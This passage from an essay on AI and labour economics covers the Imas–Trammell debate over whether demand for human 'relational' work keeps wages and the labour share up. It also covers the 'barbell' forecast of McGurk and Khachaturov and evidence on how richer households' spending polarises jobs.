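In the interview with Patel, Imas replied that tycoons have usually wanted others to admire them, and have ended up building libraries and buying things. Trammell thought accumulators had not taken over the economy in the past because they died and left their money to heirs who squandered it or foundations that spent it, which could change if people lived longer. Imas accepted that someone who simply liked accumulating would behave as Trammell described, and had no answer for the case where a few such people held most of the wealth.

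### What Imas and Trammell disagree about

In his essay, Imas replies that Trammell's question is about the labour share in the very long run, while his own is about which sectors people will spend on and work in as AI makes standard goods cheap. Workers could therefore move into the relational sector even as the share of total income going to wages falls, and Imas says that it may well fall.

Trammell replied beneath Imas's essay that, in that case, his own analysis is the one that bears on the labour share. He also objected that the formal model behind the essay omits new goods. Growth brings people both more money and new products, but today's richer households choose from the same products as everyone else, so their spending shows only how people behave with more money. Trammell argued that the rich have spent more on human work than the poor since the Dark Ages, and that people are now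 hundreds of times richer, yet the share that goes to human performers is still about zero. He therefore thinks a billionaire's spending is a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend when they become that rich.

The two questions are not as separate as Imas suggests, because he also claims that the labour share will not shrink to zero, and he and Trammell disagree about that. In the interview, Imas conceded that if machine-made goods multiply fast enough and human ones do not, people could have all the human services they want while the labour share goes to zero. Trammell expects this but said that "it could go either way".

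Much of the dispute is about which jobs to count as relational. Trammell's historical argument uses singers, but Imas said in the interview that performers are the wrong comparison. He prefers the example of a doctor. AI might fill in the insurance forms and work out the diagnosis while a person explains it to the patient and offers support. If patients paid more for that than for a fully automated service, the doctor's job would belong to the relational sector. With doctors, teachers and carers included, the sector accounts for a large share of today's spending, and that share may have been growing for a long time.

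But their pay today includes pay for all the tasks that machines can't yet do. In the interview, Trammell said that nothing has been completely automated so far, if one counts the workers who make the machines. Even for computers and electronics, which are among the most automated products, he said that only about 50% of the income along the whole supply chain goes to capital. Past automation always left work for people somewhere, so the history that Imas relies on can't show what would happen if machines could do everything except be human.

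Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* praises Imas's essay and offers another reason to expect jobs to survive. It argues that even if AI can soon do most of a junior analyst's tasks, the job won't necessarily disappear. This could protect many people for a time, whether or not customers care who does the work. But it doesn't answer Trammell, who assumes that machines can eventually do the whole job.

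Imas told Patel that the necessary data do not exist. He wants researchers to ask people what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one task left to a person. Suppose a family that earns $50,000 would pay $10 extra to hear a diagnosis from a human doctor. If a family that earns $100,000 would pay $25 extra, the human premium rises faster than income, as Imas's argument requires. If it would pay only $15, the premium would take a smaller share of the budget as people got richer. Repeating the survey every few years would also begin to answer Trammell, because families would be weighing the human doctor against new goods.

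In the interview, Imas also described how his argument could fail. Horses disappeared from the roads because people wanted only transport and could get it another way. If most customers want only the result of a person's work, workers are in the same position as the horses. In the experiments where buyers had to pay for stories or computer games, most behaved as if they wanted only the result. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on nursing or teaching.

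Pay could rise even if labour's share of income fell. If workers' share of a country's income fell from 60% to 10% while the economy grew tenfold, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. In Trammell's second formula, a unit of human work always buys one unit of machine-made goods, so workers who owned nothing would fall far behind the owners of machines without becoming poorer. Trammell thinks wages will probably rise once machines can do everything people can, although he says they might fall to zero if human services come to seem a poor use of time.

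### The barbell

Even if demand for human work stays high, it may go to only a few workers. McGurk and Khachaturov forecast that AI will split the economy into a barbell. At one end, the owners of AI systems and the computers they run on take a growing share of the value. At the other, a small group of workers earn a high premium because buyers want a particular person and can verify that they are getting that person. The many people who write, design, plan and coordinate for a living are in between.

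McGurk and Khachaturov don't expect everyone in the middle to lose their job. A copywriter may produce more with AI, but so can thousands of people who previously could not write good copy. Her skill becomes less scarce, so she has less power to ask for better pay. Being human does not move her to the other end of the barbell unless her customers care who wrote the copy.

The premium for human-made goods may also depend on how much buyers can spend. If a smaller share of income goes to wages, ordinary households have less to spend on human work. Most of the demand would then come from rich buyers who want status, especially the owners of AI, and from institutions, such as courts and hospitals, that need a person to take responsibility.

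For a given amount of spending, a higher premium on human-made goods also supports fewer jobs. Suppose the AI owners in one region spend $10 million a year on hand-painted portraits. That supports 200 painters earning $50,000 each. If portraits become so prized that each painter earns $500,000, the same spending supports only 20. Employing all 200 at the higher rate would take $100 million a year.

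There is some evidence that spending by richer households helps workers at the top and bottom more than those in the middle. *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* finds that the sectors richer people favour employ many high-skilled and low-skilled workers. In the paper's model, this explained 42% of the rise in high-skilled workers' relative wages from 1980 to 2016 and 210% of the rise for low-skilled workers. The second figure is above 100% because other changes held low-skilled wages back. About a quarter of the effect came from incomes becoming more unequal.

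This agrees with McGurk and Khachaturov about the middle, but not about who does well. Cleaners and waiters gained from richer customers without a certificate or a famous name. That fits Harrod's point that inequality makes servants affordable. If the owners of AI become much richer than everyone else, they could employ many people at modest wages, and human service could be common in rich households without making the workers well off.

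McGurk and Khachaturov have a similar worry about care. They expect customers to pay a premium for therapists, tutors and carers because they want a relationship with a person. But women, migrants and low-paid workers do much of this work and may not receive the extra money. McGurk and Khachaturov also warn that having to sell their warmth and attention all day would exhaust these workers. Lawyers and doctors are in a stronger position for as long as the law requires a qualified person.

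The barbell is a conditional forecast, and McGurk and Khachaturov list organised labour, competition law and public ownership of AI infrastructure among the things that could prevent it. The distribution of income affects demand as well as fairness. If 1,000 AI owners each order one portrait a year, and a painter can finish 25 a year, they provide work for 40 painters. If the same wealth were spread over a million households and each ordered one portrait every 20 years, there would be work for 2,000.

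Imas, Trammell and Patel discussed how governments could spread that wealth. Imas worried that people living on a government cheque would depend on whoever was in power, whereas shareholders would have property rights. But somebody would have to choose the shares, and Patel asked what would happen if a leading AI company collapsed and an unknown robotics firm took over its business.
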